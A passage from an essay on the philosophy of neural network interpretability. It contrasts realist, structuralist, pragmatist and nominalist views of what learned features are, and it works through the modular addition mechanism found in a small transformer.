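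A separate dispute concerns where the patterns are. In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman question whether language models and formal linguistics converge on the same patterns. According to Futrell and Mahowald, they also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the account has things backwards. Dennett's favourite example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules and produce complex patterns, including shapes that seem to travel. In language, by contrast, a tidy theory describes a messy system. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably no particular thing in their heads that is the belief.

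For features, it makes a practical difference whether the pattern is in the data or in the network. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) describes training as a search for real patterns in the data. If "coffee" is a pattern in the text, a latent can track it even in a network with random weights, as Heap et al. found for words in general. A feature of the network has to be a pattern in what the network does with the text. Studies of a trained model's activations can easily confuse the two kinds of pattern.

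There might also be no short description to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, explanatory optimism, and they regard it as a conjecture. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats it as a pragmatic hope, and the paper's formal results don't depend on it. If a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, attempts to compress them will fail. On Dennett's view there would then be no features to discover, but a realist could still believe that the network has definite variables that are too complicated for anyone to understand.

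### Nominalism and the spectrum of features

Nominalists think that only particular things exist, and that what we call a type is a group we have made by using one word for many things. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", was a nominalist. He thought that we prefer "green" to "grue" because of our history of using the word successfully, and not because nature prefers it. A nominalist about features could argue as follows:

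1. A run of a network contains particular activations, and nothing in it is a type.
2. The activations and the weights fully determine the output.
3. We can group the same activations in endlessly many ways.
4. The group we call a feature is therefore our own classification.

The strongest objection to nominalism is that the network also classifies, as when a later neuron responds to all blue objects and nothing else. Lewis appealed to natural properties to answer a similar worry. The nominalist can reply that the neuron's responses are particular events too, and that they resemble one another because the same weights produced them. This explains why the group is useful without assuming that a type exists. But a nominalist who makes this reply gives up the claim that the grouping is arbitrary, which is the part of nominalism that would matter to an interpretability researcher.

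The choice between types and mere groups may also be too coarse. A former interpretability researcher has proposed a spectrum of features from memorised cases to the true primitives of a computation. In the four-object example, suppose someone tests a network on 20 pictures of blue and red squares and circles. One explanation has 20 features, one for each picture. Another has four, one for each kind of object. The most compact has two variables, colour and shape.

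All three can describe the network's behaviour on the 20 pictures perfectly, but they differ in what they predict beyond those pictures. The memorised list makes no prediction about a new picture. The four cases cover a new picture of a blue square but not one of a blue triangle. The two variables suggest what should happen with the triangle, and what should happen if someone changes only the colour inside the network.

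The middle of the spectrum is still useful. Software testers often divide possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and test each class once. If a network behaves uniformly within each of four classes, a researcher can test it the same way without knowing its variables. Even the memorised end is sometimes right. A network can't work out celebrities' birthdays from a rule, so a feature for each birthday would accurately describe what it has learned.

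Good reconstruction by a very wide SAE doesn't show that its latents are determinate types. Smith cites Leo Gao's observation that a dictionary with no limit on its size could use one latent for every data point. Reconstruction would be perfect, but each latent would only label one of the nominalist's particular instances.

### Modular addition

The best examples of true primitives come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, especially modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 = 3. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how a small trained transformer does this with 113 in place of 12.

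The network represents each number as an angle, or rather as several angles at different frequencies. For a single frequency *w*, it turns the inputs *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb* and combines them with the standard identities:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb .$$

On the 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The angle-sum identities give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine of the sum and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sine. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

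The cosines and sines are among the best examples of real variables. They appear in the weights, they explain the network's answer to every possible question, and nobody would have thought of them from the task alone. They are also specific to the network. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn a different algorithm for the same task, which averages the two inputs' positions on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. Researchers can check which algorithm a given network uses.

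Even here, the account of one step changed repeatedly. The identities require multiplication, and the network's MLP has no part that multiplies. Nanda and colleagues checked the MLP on every possible input and concluded that it behaved as if it multiplied, without explaining how. One of the researchers later suggested that it used the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with straight line segments in place of the squares. A later analysis found instead that the MLP approximates an integral whose value is the required expression.

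A realist can find some support in this history, because each account was more accurate than the last and the angles stayed the same. A structuralist can point out that a set of relations between the MLP's inputs and outputs survived, while the supposed mechanism changed twice. Both readings are fair, but nobody has a comparably complete account of a large language model, where researchers cannot check every input and have no formula to compare the network with.

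### What would favour each view

Some of these positions make different predictions about what better methods will find.

| View | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Realism | Methods with different assumptions arrive at the same variables, and edits to those variables predict behaviour on new inputs better than edits to any rival set |
| Structuralism | Individual latents keep changing from method to method, while the subspaces and the effects of edits stay the same |
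| Pragmatism | The best units change with the task, and no single set does well on all of them |
| Real patterns | A short description keeps predicting well, although no neuron, direction or subspace corresponds to it |
| Nominalism about the groupings | Every proposed feature needs a new list of exceptions for each new set of texts |

Constructive empiricism is not in the table because no observation could favour it over realism. The two differ only about what to believe beyond what can be observed. Strict nominalism can't be tested against realism either, because it is compatible with features that never fail, as long as nobody concludes that types exist. Only the claim that our groupings are arbitrary can be tested.

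Other disagreements are mostly about wording. A realist who ignores the order and scale of latents, and accepts that rotating the residual stream changes nothing, already believes in features only up to a class of equivalent descriptions, which a structuralist would call the structure. The two disagree only if the realist insists that one of these descriptions is the true one, and it is hard to see what that could mean for a rotation.

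Pragmatist and realist views also converge as the pragmatist tries to answer more questions. If the questions cover every input and every possible intervention, the simplest explanation that answers them all is what most realists mean by the true one. If several explanations do equally well, neither side has grounds for reporting just one. Dennett declined to say whether his own view was a kind of realism or instrumentalism, and for features the answer would not change any experiment.

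The disagreement matters in practice when two decompositions both work and a researcher has to decide whether to keep looking. A pluralist such as Williams would let one team use colours and shapes and another use objects, depending on what each wants to explain. A realist would test which of them the later layers use by editing the colour of a red circle. In a large network, the realist may find that some later neurons respond to anything blue and others only to blue squares. The realist would then have to accept both sets of features, and the pluralist would have learned that the network uses both, which could not be inferred from what each team wanted to explain.
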